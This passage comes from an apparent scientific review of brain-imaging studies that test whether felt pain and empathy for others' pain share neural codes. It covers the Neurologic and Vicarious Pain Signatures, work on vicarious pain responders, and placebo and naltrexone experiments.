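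The NPS also responds to painless warmth. In the second group, its score was higher for strong but painless warmth than for mild warmth every time, and Wager and colleagues accept that it partly reflects how strongly something is stimulating the body. A person looking at a photograph receives no such stimulation, so that part of the score can't rise, however much they share the other person's suffering. *Distinct Brain Systems Mediate the Effects of Nociceptive Input and Self-Regulation* describes the NPS as a marker for one component of pain, probably a combination of bodily input and unpleasantness. The early experiments could not separate the two, since people's ratings of how strong a pain is and how unpleasant it is usually correlate above 0.9.

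### Physical pain and romantic rejection

A useful pain signature should not respond to distress that isn't pain. Wager and colleagues tested the Neurologic Pain Signature (NPS) in 40 people who had recently been through an unwanted break-up and still felt rejected. In the scanner, participants looked at a photograph of their ex-partner or a close friend on some trials and felt painful heat or warmth on others. The NPS response was stronger to painful heat than to the ex-partner's photograph in 95% of people, but stronger to the ex-partner's photograph than to the friend's in only 56%, which is no better than chance.

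The same group had earlier drawn the opposite conclusion from these 40 people's scans. *Social rejection shares somatosensory representations with physical pain* (2011) reported that thinking about the ex-partner activated even the secondary somatosensory cortex and the posterior insula, which are associated with the sensory side of pain. The group inferred a shared representation from overlapping activity, as in much of the work on empathy.

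Woo, Koban and colleagues (2014), in *Separate neural representations for physical pain and social rejection*, added 20 people to their earlier study and analysed the patterns of brain activity. Painful heat and an ex-partner's photograph made people feel equally bad, and both activated the cingulate, the insula and the secondary somatosensory cortex. But a predictor trained to recognise painful heat distinguished it from warmth in 92% of people, and the ex-partner's photograph from a friend's in only 59%. A predictor trained to recognise rejection distinguished the photographs in 80% and heat from warmth in 59%. Neither 59% was significantly above chance. The team withdrew their earlier interpretation and attributed the change to the method of analysis, not the extra participants.

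The training made this outcome more likely. Each predictor was trained to separate its own condition from all the others, so a photograph of an ex-partner counted as "not pain" for the pain predictor. Any activity common to heat and rejection was useless for telling them apart. Woo and colleagues chose this approach to find patterns specific to each experience. When they looked for common patterns, they trained on heat against warmth and on ex-partner against friend, one small region at a time. Some regions showed transfer, including the right temporoparietal junction and the striatum, but none of the main regions for pain did.

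They also trained predictors on one patch of the cingulate, which were 85% accurate for heat and 71% for rejection. When they tested each predictor on the other condition, accuracy was 50% and 51%. These transfer results add little evidence, because the team had picked that patch for its lack of transfer.

### Separate modifiability

Woo and colleagues base their case on separate modifiability, meaning that heat changed only the pain pattern and rejection changed only the rejection pattern. Either result alone would be much less informative. If the pain pattern measured salience, for example, an ex-partner's face might have failed to affect it just because a face is less salient than painful heat. But if the rejection pattern measured salience too, the heat should have affected it even more than the face did. The heat had no detectable effect on it, so the two patterns can't both measure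 salience. The same argument applies to arousal, attention or general unpleasantness.

Felt and observed pain could still share one component and differ in several others, and a predictor trained for accuracy may rely mostly on the differences.

### Heat and pictures of injuries

Krishnan and colleagues applied the same reasoning to empathy. They argued that comparing two patterns is informative about shared pain only if each pattern represents pain, and they set three criteria. The pattern should track how much pain people report (sensitivity), not respond to painless events (specificity), and work for different forms of pain (generalisation). In their view, the common patterns that Corradi-Dell'Acqua's team had found failed the first two.

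In the main experiment, 28 people had two scanning sessions on different days. In one, they felt heat of 46, 47 or 48°C on the left forearm or foot for 11 seconds at a time. In the other, they looked at pictures of mild, moderate or severe injuries to other people's right hands and feet, also for 11 seconds at a time, and were told to imagine that each injury was happening to them. After each trial they rated the pain on the same scale, and the average ratings for the two sessions were almost identical.

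The ratings matched, but they measured different things. After the heat, people rated the pain they had felt, whereas after a picture, they rated how much pain they might feel in that situation. Someone could look calmly at a picture of a crushed toe and still give it a high rating, so the experiment may have matched real pain with a judgement about hypothetical pain.

The team applied the NPS to both sessions and trained a new predictor, the Vicarious Pain Signature (VPS), on the picture ratings. The table shows the percentage of people for whom each predictor scored the strongest heat above the mildest, or the worst injuries above the mildest.

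| Predictor | Heat | Injury pictures |
|---|---|---|
| NPS | 100% | 32% |
| New predictor trained on this heat | 96% | 50% |
| VPS | 64% | 100% |
| VPS without the visual cortex | 64% | 93% |
| Anterior insula only, trained on heat | 89% | below 54% |
| Anterior insula only, trained on pictures | below 54% | 71% |
| Midcingulate only, trained on heat | 75% | below 54% |
| Midcingulate only, trained on pictures | below 54% | 57% |

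The first row is the best evidence in the paper. Worse injuries are presumably more arousing and harder to ignore than mild ones, yet NPS responses to them were higher in only 9 of 28 people. If observers reused the neural code that the NPS measures, the responses should have increased with severity. The new predictor trained on the same participants' responses to heat also failed on the pictures, so the result doesn't depend on a peculiarity of the NPS.

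The evidence in the other direction is weaker. The VPS ranked the heat correctly in 18 of 28 people, which is not significantly better than chance. But the sample is so small that the margin of error for this accuracy runs from about 45% to 80%, so there could easily be a modest amount of transfer.

The two signatures also depend on different regions. The VPS relies on the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, the temporoparietal junction, the posterior cingulate and the amygdala. These regions largely fit the inferential account of vicarious pain. They also fit the task, since imagining oneself in a stranger's situation and estimating the pain is fairly reflective.

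### The effect of looking at a picture

Pictures of injuries, whether mild or severe, lowered the NPS response below its resting level. The NPS has negative weights in parts of the visual cortex, the superior temporal sulcus and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Krishnan and colleagues traced the drop to these regions, which the pictures activated. So although NPS responses were higher for heat than for pictures in all 28 people, much of that difference could come from looking at a picture.

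The negative weights might also hide a real response. If a worse injury raised activity in the insula and the visual cortex by one unit each, and their weights were 1 and −1, the score would not change. The team checked this by recalculating the NPS using only the regions that Neurosynth links positively to pain. The score still rose steeply with the heat and stayed flat across the pictures, so cancellation by the visual regions doesn't explain why the NPS failed to track the pictured injuries.

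The sessions also differed in the timing of the pain and in the limbs involved, but neither difference explains the result. Heat pain peaks after the heat has stopped, yet neither signature responded to the other kind of pain at any point in the trial. The heat and the pictures involved opposite limbs, but a left-right mirror image of the VPS still ranked the pictures correctly in 79% of people and the heat in 50%.

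Because every picture showed an injury, the VPS might track how much pain a person would be in, how gruesome the picture is, or how much effort it takes to imagine being in that situation.

### The insula and the midcingulate

Most theories of shared pain concern the anterior insula and midcingulate cortex, not the whole brain. As in earlier studies, both regions were active during the heat and the pictures. Where the activity overlapped, NPS and VPS weights correlated at −0.31 in the anterior insula and −0.41 in the midcingulate, compared with −0.03 across the brain. Krishnan and colleagues interpreted the negative correlations as a lack of any positive shared representation.

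Those correlations are less precise than they would be if every voxel were independent. The insula overlap contained 349 voxels, but the team had blurred the scans by 8 millimetres, and only about five or six cubes of that width fit into the overlap. A correlation of −0.31 from so few independent values is very weak evidence. The equivalent number in the cingulate is about 18, still too few for −0.41 to be convincing. When the team instead trained predictors on each person's unblurred data, the correlations averaged 0.02 and 0.04, neither significantly different from zero.

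The failed transfer in these regions is also hard to interpret. In the midcingulate, a predictor trained and tested on pictures reached only 57% accuracy, which is at chance, so there was almost nothing to transfer. In the insula it reached 71%, which is barely significant. Transfer accuracy was below 54%, but the margin of error extends to about 70%, so the insula data can barely distinguish no transfer from complete transfer.

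The team also searched the whole brain with 181,129 overlapping spheres, training a predictor in each. The best predictor trained on heat explained 6% of the variation in heat ratings, and the best trained on pictures explained 1.8% of the variation in picture ratings. Predictors trained on pictures explained at most 1.7% of the variation in heat ratings, and those trained on heat explained at most 1.1% of the variation in picture ratings. No result for pictures, and no transfer in either direction, remained significant after correction for the number of spheres searched.

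Krishnan and colleagues conclude that local patterns are not enough to represent vicarious pain, and that its representation is spread across many regions. That may be right, but their search of local patterns failed to detect vicarious pain even when trained on it, so it can't rule out a code common to felt and vicarious pain.

### Hands and feet

If observers simulate the sensory side of pain, seeing an injured hand should activate the part of the body map that responds to pain in one's own hand. Krishnan and colleagues trained predictors to tell upper from lower limbs, with 93% accuracy for both heat and pictures. For heat, the informative regions, as expected, included the primary somatosensory cortex and the middle and posterior insula. For pictures, the information came from areas such as the medial prefrontal cortex, the anterior cingulate and the supplementary motor area, which helps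 to plan movement. None of the regions expected for heat contributed to the picture predictions in either hemisphere.

This is fairly direct evidence against sensory simulation, at least in people who were trying to imagine the injury in their own bodies. It is less clear whether the second map has anything to do with pain. Pictures of feet differ from pictures of hands whether or not anyone is hurt, and imagining one's own foot differs from imagining one's own hand, so pictures of uninjured hands and feet might have produced the same map.

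### Two further samples

To test whether the NPS generalises, the team used data from two other projects. In one, 28 women felt weaker and stronger pressure on the right thumbnail, and the NPS response was higher for the stronger pressure in 71% of them. Having only five trials at each pressure level probably limited the accuracy. Together with the results for heat and electric shocks, this is reasonable evidence that the NPS works for several kinds of pain.

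The other project had 15 participants, who received shocks to the ankle and separately judged whether people in photographs were in pain. The NPS was higher for the shocks in all 15. The VPS was higher for the photographs in 11 of 15. The average VPS difference was significant, but the forced-choice count was not. Krishnan and colleagues call this a replication of the dissociation, but it shows only that the signatures can distinguish shocks from photographs and does not test whether either one tracks the severity of the other kind of pain.

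The participants also saw photographs of hands and feet in harmless situations, which provided half of what was needed for a better test. But the reported analysis compares the painful photographs with a resting baseline and with the shocks.

By the team's own criteria, the NPS does well, but the VPS is not yet as well supported. The VPS is sensitive, and a second sample gives limited evidence that it generalises. Apart from its failure to track heat, the main evidence that it is specific is that its weights are uncorrelated with those of two other patterns, one for romantic rejection and one for unpleasant pictures. This evidence is weak because weights are a poor guide to activity. Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test many other emotions. The same participants had tasted something bitter in a third session, but the team kept those results for a separate paper. Li and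 colleagues have since applied both signatures to three other sets of scans.

### Why earlier studies disagreed

The editor who reviewed the paper for *eLife* found it compelling but was puzzled that so many studies had concluded the opposite. Krishnan and colleagues replied with three reasons. Earlier researchers had concentrated on two regions where the experiences looked similar and ignored the differences, although Lamm, Decety and Singer had reported "more differences than similarities". Many had compared pain with loosely matched harmless conditions, so attention or arousal could have produced the overlap. Most had mapped average activity instead of patterns of activity.

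The second reason seems the most important. Krishnan's main tests compared severe pain with mild pain, whereas the earlier studies compared pain with no pain. If the anterior insula responds about equally to mild and severe injuries, Krishnan's results would be correct about the coding of severity but would be little evidence about whether observers share any of the pain.

### A common code that both signatures would miss

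Suppose stronger heat raises voxel A by 4 units, a worse injury picture raises voxel B by 4, and either one raises voxel C by 1. If noise adds about 1 unit of random variation to the change in each voxel, the best weights on A, B and C are (4, 0, 1) for heat and (0, 4, 1) for pictures.

The heat predictor scores stronger heat 17 points higher (4 × 4 + 1 × 1) and is right almost every time. It scores worse pictures only 1 point higher, which is small compared with the noise in voxel A, so it is right about 60% of the time. In a sample of 28, that usually wouldn't differ significantly from chance. The two sets of weights have a correlation of −0.85. Yet a predictor that used voxel C alone would be right 84% of the time for both heat and pictures.

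This example satisfies separate modifiability for practical purposes and still contains a shared code. It doesn't show that the insula has a voxel like C. The predictors limited to the insula would probably have detected one that strong, but they could have missed a weaker one because, as Krishnan and colleagues concede, the predictors were not optimised to find a common code.

*The Anatomy of Suffering* (Zaki, Wager and colleagues, 2016) made the general point two months before Krishnan's paper appeared. Unusually, Wager and Tania Singer were both co-authors. They agree that a pattern trained on heat to the arm tests the strong assumption that empathy changes the activity coding the intensity of that particular stimulus. If that assumption is false, felt and observed pain may still share features that the training didn't capture.

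They suspect that unpleasantness is one such feature. Studies that found separate patterns had usually asked people how intense the pain was, while studies that found shared patterns had usually asked how unpleasant it was, and the question may have drawn attention to different parts of the experience. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Zaki's group note that the two ratings are often nearly interchangeable, and in Corradi-Dell'Acqua's 2011 experiment, the task people did while viewing the pictures had nothing to do with pain.

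*A distributed brain response predicting the facial expression of acute nociceptive pain* provides independent evidence that a pain signature can miss part of a person's own pain. Researchers recorded volunteers' faces during painful heat, and the existing signatures could not predict how much pain the faces expressed. This makes the signatures' lack of response to someone else's pain less surprising.

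Zaki and colleagues propose asking which components of pain are shared in empathy, instead of arguing about whether empathy "counts" as pain. They divide hitting one's hand with a hammer into ten components, including the pain's location and intensity, general discomfort, arousal, the shift of attention and the urge to make the pain stop. Researchers would test a brain pattern that responds to pain on a long series of other events, such as gut pain, the threat of a shock, disgusting pictures, lost money and maths problems, happening both to the participant and to someone else. A pattern that responded to pain and threats but not to disgust, whoever was affected, would suggest a shared sense of how bad pain feels. One that also responded to maths problems would suggest shared arousal.

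This programme is sensible but very large. With ten ingredients on the list, some overlap between felt and observed pain is almost guaranteed, so the dispute is worth having only over the ingredients that are particular to pain.

Even a complete set of such tests would not establish whether the same neurons respond to felt and observed pain. Woo and colleagues argue that different fMRI patterns do at least indicate different neural codes, but Zaki and colleagues are more cautious. Mirror neurons respond both when an animal or person acts and when they see the same action. In recordings from the relevant areas, only about 10% of cells did this, while the rest responded only to the individual's own actions. Because fMRI averages over all these cells, the patterns it measures transfer poorly from one's own actions to other people's. A region with the same proportions for pain could therefore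 fail Krishnan's test even though one in ten of its neurons responded to both felt and observed pain.

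## Later tests: new samples, people who feel others' pain, and imagined pain

About a quarter of people say they feel pain in their own bodies when they see someone else hurt. The pattern studies described so far did not separate these people from other volunteers. If a shared code exists only in this group, or is much stronger there, averaging over 28 ordinary volunteers could easily hide it. Li and colleagues at the University of Sussex call these people vicarious pain responders and everyone else non-responders. In 2024 they used this distinction to re-examine the published signatures.

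### The signatures on new scans

They applied the NPS and both versions of the VPS, without retraining, to three sets of scans. In all three, people received no painful stimulation and looked at pictures of hands and feet in painful and harmless situations, from the set that Jackson, Meltzoff and Decety had used in 2005.

The tasks differed across the three sets. In the first, 40 people (22 of them responders) saw each picture for five and a half seconds and then rated any pain they felt in their own bodies. In the second, 71 people from a study of drinking habits saw each picture for two seconds and pressed a key to say whether it was painful. They imagined the scene happening to themselves in some blocks and to a stranger in others. In the third, 64 people (39 responders) only looked at the pictures. The table shows where painful pictures scored significantly higher than harmless ones on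 each signature.

| Scans | NPS | Krishnan's VPS | Zhou's VPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 people rating their own pain | Yes | No | Yes |
| 71 people imagining themselves | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same 71 imagining a stranger | No | No | Yes |
| 64 people just looking | Yes | No | No |

Different comparisons could explain why the NPS column seems to contradict Krishnan's result, in which worse injuries raised the NPS in only 32% of people. Krishnan compared severe injuries with mild ones, while Li compared injuries with no injury. Both results would occur if the NPS responds to the fact that someone is hurt, about equally strongly for a pinch and a crushed finger.

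It is also doubtful that the NPS detected pain in these scans. Li's team calculated the score separately for each of the NPS's 15 regions. The largest differences between painful and harmless pictures came from the right anterior insula and the midcingulate, where activation studies had found overlap since 2004. The weights in these two regions are positive overall, so a general rise in activity there increases the score whatever its pattern. Li's team also mentions an earlier study in which the NPS distinguished levels of emotional intensity in unpleasant pictures better than chance, though its scores did not rise steadily with intensity. None of the three sets included unpleasant pictures without pain, so they can't rule out a response to emotion in general.

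Krishnan's VPS did surprisingly badly, given that its training used pictures from the same collection. It succeeded only when people imagined the injury happening to themselves, as Krishnan's participants had, and even then it was right for only 43 of 71 people. Li's team suspect that it measures perspective-taking more than vicarious pain. They may be right, but it did only slightly better when people imagined themselves than when they imagined a stranger, and the difference was far from significant (p = 0.64). A simpler explanation is that the training included no harmless pictures, so the VPS could have learned to rank injuries by severity without learning to distinguish a mild injury from none.

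Zhou's signature failed in the one dataset where people looked at pictures without any other task, even though Zhou's participants had done the same. Perhaps some people in that dataset stopped paying attention, because a new picture appeared every four seconds and they had nothing else to do.

### Responders and non-responders

Across the first and third sets, the NPS was right for 45 of 57 responders (79%) and 25 of 43 non-responders (58%). The difference is significant (p = 0.025), but it would not have been if the NPS had been wrong for two more responders. The figure for non-responders is compatible with chance, and also with anything up to about 72%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the response is unique to responders or just greater in them. Neither version of the VPS distinguished the two groups at all, which counts against it as a measure of vicarious pain.

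The obvious interpretation is that responders feel something like pain and the NPS detects it. Responders typically rate the feeling at about 3 out of 10. Li's team compare it to phantom limb pain, which also occurs without a current injury. They also point out that the standard definition of pain includes experiences that only resemble those caused by tissue damage.

But responders may also find the pictures more upsetting. Responders whose vicarious pain is general and emotional rather than localised report more symptoms of blood and injury phobia. Fear could raise activity in the insula and cingulate even if no neural code for pain were involved. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to show both groups something frightening or disgusting that did not involve pain.

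The grouping is only moderately reliable. When people take the questionnaire twice, the number of videos that cause them pain correlates at 0.63, but whether they feel the pain in a specific place correlates at only 0.30. That low figure may be one reason why responders with localised pain and those with general pain had similar NPS results in these scans. An earlier study by the same team did find that responders with localised pain differed from the others in an electrical brain signal linked to sensorimotor regions.

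### Shocks to oneself and to an experimenter

The 64 people in the third set also took part in an electric-shock experiment that Li and colleagues published in January 2025. The two papers are therefore not independent evidence about responders, although the shock experiment has the advantage of including first-hand pain.

The design resembled the couples experiment, with an unfamiliar experimenter in place of the partner. In a practice session, she sat beside the participant and pretended to get shocks, but never received any. In the scanner, an arrow showed who would be next. A second later, one, two or three lightning bolts appeared, meaning no pain, low pain or high pain. On the participant's own trials, the shock came with the bolts. A supposedly live video of the experimenter's hand or foot looked the same at every level, so only the bolts indicated how much pain she was supposedly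 in.

During practice, non-responders tended to rate their own pain as worse than the experimenter's for the same number of bolts, while responders rated the two more equally. Responders also tolerated less current at the highest level, particularly those with general vicarious pain. After the scan, non-responders said they had thought more about themselves during the experimenter's shocks, while responders said they had thought more about her.

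On the participants' own trials, average activity in the insula, midcingulate and somatosensory cortex rose with the pain level. On the experimenter's trials, only activity in the early visual cortex tracked the level, presumably because it responded to the number of bolts. This analysis showed neither the usual response of the insula and cingulate to another person's pain nor any difference between the groups.

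The team then trained predictors on the insula, the midcingulate, the somatosensory cortex and all three together, separately in each hemisphere. One set distinguished the participant's trials from the experimenter's. These predictors worked in all eight cases but were less accurate for responders, which the team interpret as a weaker boundary between self and other. The practice ratings fit this interpretation. However, the analysis included the painless trials, so it tested the difference between self and other in general. If responders paid more attention to the experimenter, their brain activity on her trials would look more like the activity on their own, whether or not they shared any pain.

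The more direct test was whether patterns transferred between the participant's own pain and the experimenter's. A predictor trained on the participant's own pain distinguished the experimenter's painful trials from her painless ones in three of the eight cases (the left and right midcingulate and the right insula). A predictor trained on the experimenter's pain transferred to the participant's own pain in all eight, but did no better than chance in any of them when tested on the experimenter's pain.

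### Transfer without decoding

Li and colleagues suggest that this combination arose because the predictor learned from weak information about the experimenter's pain but was then tested on a person's own pain, where the information is strong. If the region's activity contained no usable information about the experimenter's pain, there should have been nothing to transfer. An example with invented numbers shows that such transfer can work in both directions.

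Suppose only one feature of a region's activity separates painful from painless trials. With the right weights, it gives 84% accuracy for a person's own pain but only 54% for the experimenter's. Training on own pain will nearly always find the right weights, so transfer to the experimenter's pain reaches 54%. Training on the experimenter's pain is much less dependable. It might get the direction right in 70% of people and backwards in the other 30%. The average accuracies are then:

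- experimenter's pain, tested on more of the same: 0.7 × 54 + 0.3 × 46 ≈ 52%
- experimenter's pain, tested on own pain: 0.7 × 84 + 0.3 × 16 ≈ 64%

With 64 people and a dozen test scans each, an accuracy of 52% would usually be indistinguishable from chance, 54% would be borderline and 64% would be highly significant. The team found roughly this. As Kaplan's group says, within-condition accuracy is only a rough upper limit, and a very noisy condition can fall below it.

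The results don't show which feature the classifier used. It could be the region's total activity, since the published methods mention no step that removes it. A painful shock increases activity throughout these regions, so a classifier with even a slight excess of positive weights would classify a person's own pain correctly. This might explain why transfer to own pain succeeded in every region, including the somatosensory cortex.

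### Whether the lightning bolts carried the transfer

The feature could also be a response to the bolts. For both people, two or three bolts meant a painful trial and one meant a painless trial, so a predictor that separated the experimenter's painful trials from her painless ones also separated the trials by number of bolts. Each participant got about 120 painful shocks over the two runs, all accompanied by two or three bolts, so by the end the bolts themselves were probably alarming.

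Other experiments show that learned signals affect these regions. In *Isolating Brain Mechanisms of Expectancy Effects on Pain*, people received the same medium heat after a signal for either high or low pain. The high-pain signal increased the NPS response to the heat, along with activity in the anterior insula and the dorsal anterior cingulate. In *Domain-General Neural Effects of Associative Learning and Expectations on Pain*, Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested taste as well as pain, giving 60 people painful heat, salty water or sugar water after learned signals. Activity in the left anterior insula helped explain how the signals changed perceived intensity, with little sign of a difference between pain and taste. Brain activity specific to pain emerged mainly when the actual strength of the stimulus varied.

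In both experiments, the signal came several seconds before the stimulus and changed the response to it. In Li's study, however, the bolts appeared at the same time as the shock, and the participant felt nothing on the experimenter's trials. The comparison therefore makes it plausible that the bolts had an effect, but doesn't prove it.

People also differ in how much cues influence their ratings. Yazdanpanah, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain*, had people rate painful heat, videos of others in pain and the effort of mentally rotating shapes. Before each trial, participants saw a row of dots that supposedly showed earlier participants' ratings but was actually random. People whose ratings of their own pain followed the dots closely tended to follow them when rating other people's pain too (r = 0.54). They also tended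 to do so when rating mental effort, so similar responses to one's own and another's pain can partly reflect a general readiness to follow cues.

The differences between responders and non-responders do not rule out the bolts as an explanation for the transfer. Only one of eight regional comparisons reached significance: in the left somatosensory cortex, transfer from the experimenter's pain to the participant's own was better for responders (p = 0.028). Responders were also more sensitive to the shocks, so they may simply have reacted more strongly to the bolts. Using unrelated symbols for the two people's pain levels would be a fairly easy remedy, because the bolts could not explain any transfer that remained.

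### A stranger's thumb and a partner's pain

Signals common to both conditions are also a problem for an experiment with a different purpose. Dressel, Nero and colleagues (2026), in *Lonelier people feel less empathic despite intact neural empathy responses*, randomly assigned 108 adults to four weeks of loving-kindness meditation or muscle relaxation, then scanned 54 of them. A device pressed painfully on the participant's thumbnail in one run and apparently on a stranger's in the other, while the participant watched the hand on video. In both runs, tones indicated whether pain might follow and then whether it was happening.

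For each person, the researchers subtracted brain activity in painless trials from activity in painful ones, separately for own and observed pain, and correlated the two resulting patterns within small spheres of voxels. The patterns were similar in the anterior insula on both sides and in the midcingulate, with average correlations between 0.11 and 0.19. These values are somewhat inflated because they come only from voxels that passed the statistical test. The meditation made no detectable difference.

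A correlation improves on simple overlap because it ignores the average level of activity. But in both runs, painful trials combined a particular tone with the sight of a probe pressing on a thumb, filmed from a similar angle. Those shared sights and sounds might account for much of the similarity, including that found in visual areas. In the right anterior insula, the pattern for a person's own fearful anticipation also resembled the pattern for the stranger's. The reported comparisons match pain with pain and fear with fear. A better test of specificity would be whether a person's own pain resembles a stranger's pain more than it resembles a stranger's fear.

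Dressel's team call their measure "neural empathy", but its relation to other measures of empathy is mixed. People who described themselves as more concerned for others had less similar patterns in the midcingulate, though this came mostly from the relaxation group. People who rated the stranger's pain closer to their own had more similar patterns in the left anterior insula. The paper reports this last result for pain in its text but for fearful anticipation in its table.

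López-Solà, Koban and colleagues (2020), in *When pain really matters*, found that the signatures stayed separate even when people watched their romantic partners in pain, a case where sharing should be more likely than with strangers. A partner's pain increased the VPS (Krishnan's version) but not the NPS, while painful heat applied to the participant increased the NPS but not the VPS. The difference between the two scores distinguished the partner's pain from the participant's own with 97% accuracy. People who felt closer to their partners had stronger VPS responses (r = 0.39, p = 0.05). Those figures imply a sample of about 26, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.67.

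This result weakens one explanation for the conflicting studies, Zaki and colleagues' suggestion that asking about unpleasantness rather than intensity might bring out the shared part of pain. According to Li's 2024 paper, López-Solà's participants rated unpleasantness, and the signatures separated anyway. But Li and colleagues also point out that the main analysis compared the partner's pain with the participant's own, not with a harmless event happening to the partner. Heat on one's own skin and the sight of someone else's pain could share a good deal of brain activity and still be distinguishable. The lack of an NPS response is also weaker evidence without a harmless visual comparison, because Krishnan had found that looking at pictures lowers the NPS score.

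### Needles and cotton buds

These results provide little evidence about whether observers share the sensory side of pain. Lulla, Christov-Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Empathy from dissimilarity*, argue that they do. Their 70 participants watched videos of a right hand being pierced by a needle, being touched by a cotton bud, or lying still. A predictor using brain activity identified which of the three they were watching up to 67% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The best results came from the left somatosensory and motor cortex, the side that would respond to touch on the viewer's own right hand.

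That location is suggestive, but the study included no first-hand pain and no videos of left hands, so it cannot show that viewers reused the sensory code for their own pain. The somatosensory cortex might respond to an object approaching a hand, and a needle and a cotton bud look and move differently.

Lulla's main idea was that empathic people have more distinct representations of what others feel. In the somatosensory cortex, people with higher scores for empathic concern showed a greater difference between the needle and the still hand. But the difference between the needle and the cotton bud, which comes closest to isolating pain, did not correlate with any of the four empathy scales. The researchers tested twelve combinations of video pairs and scales. The strongest link between the needle and empathic concern had a p-value of about 0.01, which would not be significant after correcting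 for all twelve tests. If the finding is real, it probably concerns how people respond to seeing something happen to a hand, painful or not.

### Imagined pain

If observers simulate the sensory side of pain, that simulation should be easiest to detect when they deliberately imagine pain in a particular part of their own body. Sun, Petre and colleagues tested this in *Precision Functional Mapping of Imagined and Experienced Pain* (2026, first posted in 2025). They scanned only nine people, but for more than seven hours each, while they felt or imagined pain at eight places on the body. With so much data per person, a failure to find a pattern is less likely to be due to noise than in an ordinary experiment.

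Felt and imagined pain both activated premotor areas and the dorsal posterior insula, which receives pain signals from the body. They also shared activity patterns across much of the brain, particularly in the dorsomedial and lateral prefrontal cortex, the hippocampus and the thalamus. But imagining pain at a given body site did not reliably reactivate the pattern for felt pain at that site in any brain region.

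An earlier study had not found this activity in the posterior insula. In *An fMRI Study Exploring the Overlap and Differences between Neural Representations*, Fairhurst, Fairhurst and colleagues (2012) asked 15 people to recall painful heat they had just felt. Recall activated most of the usual pain regions, but not the posterior insula on the side opposite the stimulus. The results may differ because recalling is a different task from imagining, or because Sun's long sessions picked up a response too weak for the earlier study to detect. Even so, the posterior insula in Sun's study was active without showing a pattern for the imagined site, so the overlap lacked the detail that a sensory code would require.

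Sun's result is hard to reconcile with de Vignemont and Jacob's sensory kind of vicarious pain, at least for most people. If people can't reproduce the pattern for a burnt hand by imagining one, they are unlikely to reproduce it while watching a stranger. The result also agrees with Krishnan's finding that pictures of injured hands and feet did not produce the body map for felt pain. A defender could reply that seeing an injury is more vivid than imagining one, or that responders with localised pain would reproduce the pattern better. Sun's study had only nine participants, too few to tell us much about the second possibility.

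The widespread shared patterns are harder to interpret. The prefrontal cortex and hippocampus are involved in attention, memory and planning, and both tasks require people to concentrate on something unpleasant in one part of the body. A shared pattern in these regions may be part of how people think about pain. That would be relevant to empathy, but it would not show that observers reuse the signal that makes an injury hurt.

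### Differences that could reconcile the results

Whether a study compares severe pain with mild pain or pain with no pain explains the most. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the NPS did not distinguish painful from harmless pictures in the 71 people from the drinking study.

The proportion of responders could explain that failure. Responders made up 55% and 61% of the two samples in which the NPS succeeded, because the Sussex group had deliberately recruited them, but they make up only about 25% of the general population. If the NPS is right for 79% of responders and 58% of non-responders, it should be right for about 63% of people in an ordinary sample, and a study of 71 people would have only about an even chance of detecting an effect of that size.

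However, the mix of people does not explain Krishnan's result. If the NPS had been 63% accurate for Krishnan's 28 participants, the chance of it being right for nine or fewer would be less than one in a thousand. So the NPS should have been right more often, even in a sample with the usual share of responders, unless the response to injury doesn't increase with severity.

Differences in task may affect the results, but the evidence is weak because the studies also varied the pictures, the timing and the participants. The comparison within the 71 people is cleaner because each of them imagined the same kind of scene happening to themselves and to a stranger. Neither version of the VPS separated painful from harmless pictures significantly better under one instruction than under the other. Attention seems more likely to matter than perspective. Among non-responders, the NPS result was close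 to significance when people had to rate every picture (p = 0.06) but not when they just looked (p = 0.97).

Cultural differences may also contribute to the disagreement, but they are unlikely to be the main reason for it. Li and colleagues cite evidence that vicarious pain is more common in East Asia, where Zhou's team trained their signature, but that signature also worked in two of the three British datasets.

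The signals that accompany pain may account for some of the common patterns, a possibility that has received too little attention. Corradi-Dell'Acqua used dark arrows, Li used lightning bolts and Dressel used tones to indicate pain in the same way for both people, and all three found common patterns. Krishnan's cues carried no information about the pain that followed, and the predictors did not transfer. Common signals can't explain every positive result, because Zhou's signature predicted heat pain without them. But they could still explain a good part of the transfer in the experiments that delivered matched pain to both people, which are otherwise the best designed for comparing the two.

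## Experiments that change one's own pain and measure empathy

Scans alone can't show whether empathy for pain depends on a person's own pain, so researchers have reduced people's own pain and checked whether their empathy fell too. If both rely on one process, a treatment that weakens it should weaken both.

These experiments can give stronger evidence against a shared process than for one. If a treatment relieves people's own pain but leaves their empathy intact, empathy can't depend much on whatever the treatment changed. If the treatment reduces both pain and empathy, the two may share a process, but the treatment may also have made people calmer or changed how they judge pain.

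### A fake painkiller and a drug that cancels it

Most of these experiments come from Claus Lamm's laboratory at the University of Vienna. They use placebo analgesia, the pain relief people get from an inactive treatment they believe in. In *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation*, Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 120 students to a placebo or control group. A doctor told the placebo group that their pill was an expensive and highly effective painkiller. To make the pill seem to work, the researchers then gave them a few medium shocks and pretended that these were the same strong shocks they had felt earlier.

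In the scanner, full-strength shocks went to the participant or, supposedly, to a woman sitting nearby, who worked for the researchers and never got a shock. Participants knew she had taken no painkiller. After some trials, they rated their own pain, her pain, or how unpleasant it felt to them when she was supposedly shocked.

The researchers measured the effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. The placebo group gave lower ratings to their own pain (d = 0.79), the woman's pain (0.52) and their own unpleasant feelings about her pain (0.44). They also had lower average activity in the anterior insula and midcingulate for their own shocks (0.46) and for hers (0.40). In the right anterior insula considered by itself, only the reduction for participants' own shocks was significant.

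Rütgen and colleagues describe the effects on felt and observed pain as similar in size because the difference between them was not significant. But with the 102 people left in the analysis, they could reliably detect only a difference larger than about half a standard deviation. Earlier in 2015, the group had found the same pattern using electrodes on the scalp. A placebo reduced the P2, an electrical wave 200 to 300 milliseconds after a stimulus, whether the shock went to the participant or to the other person.

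The next experiment, which had no scanning, used naltrexone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors. Placebo analgesia seems to depend partly on the body's own opioids. All 50 people in the analysis went through the placebo procedure and then took another pill, supposedly to strengthen the painkiller. For half of them, this pill contained naltrexone. The naltrexone group rated their own pain (0.62), the woman's pain (0.70) and their unpleasant feelings (0.63) higher than the others did. Their ratings were close to those of the control group in the scanning experiment, so naltrexone seems to have cancelled the placebo effect on both pain and empathy.

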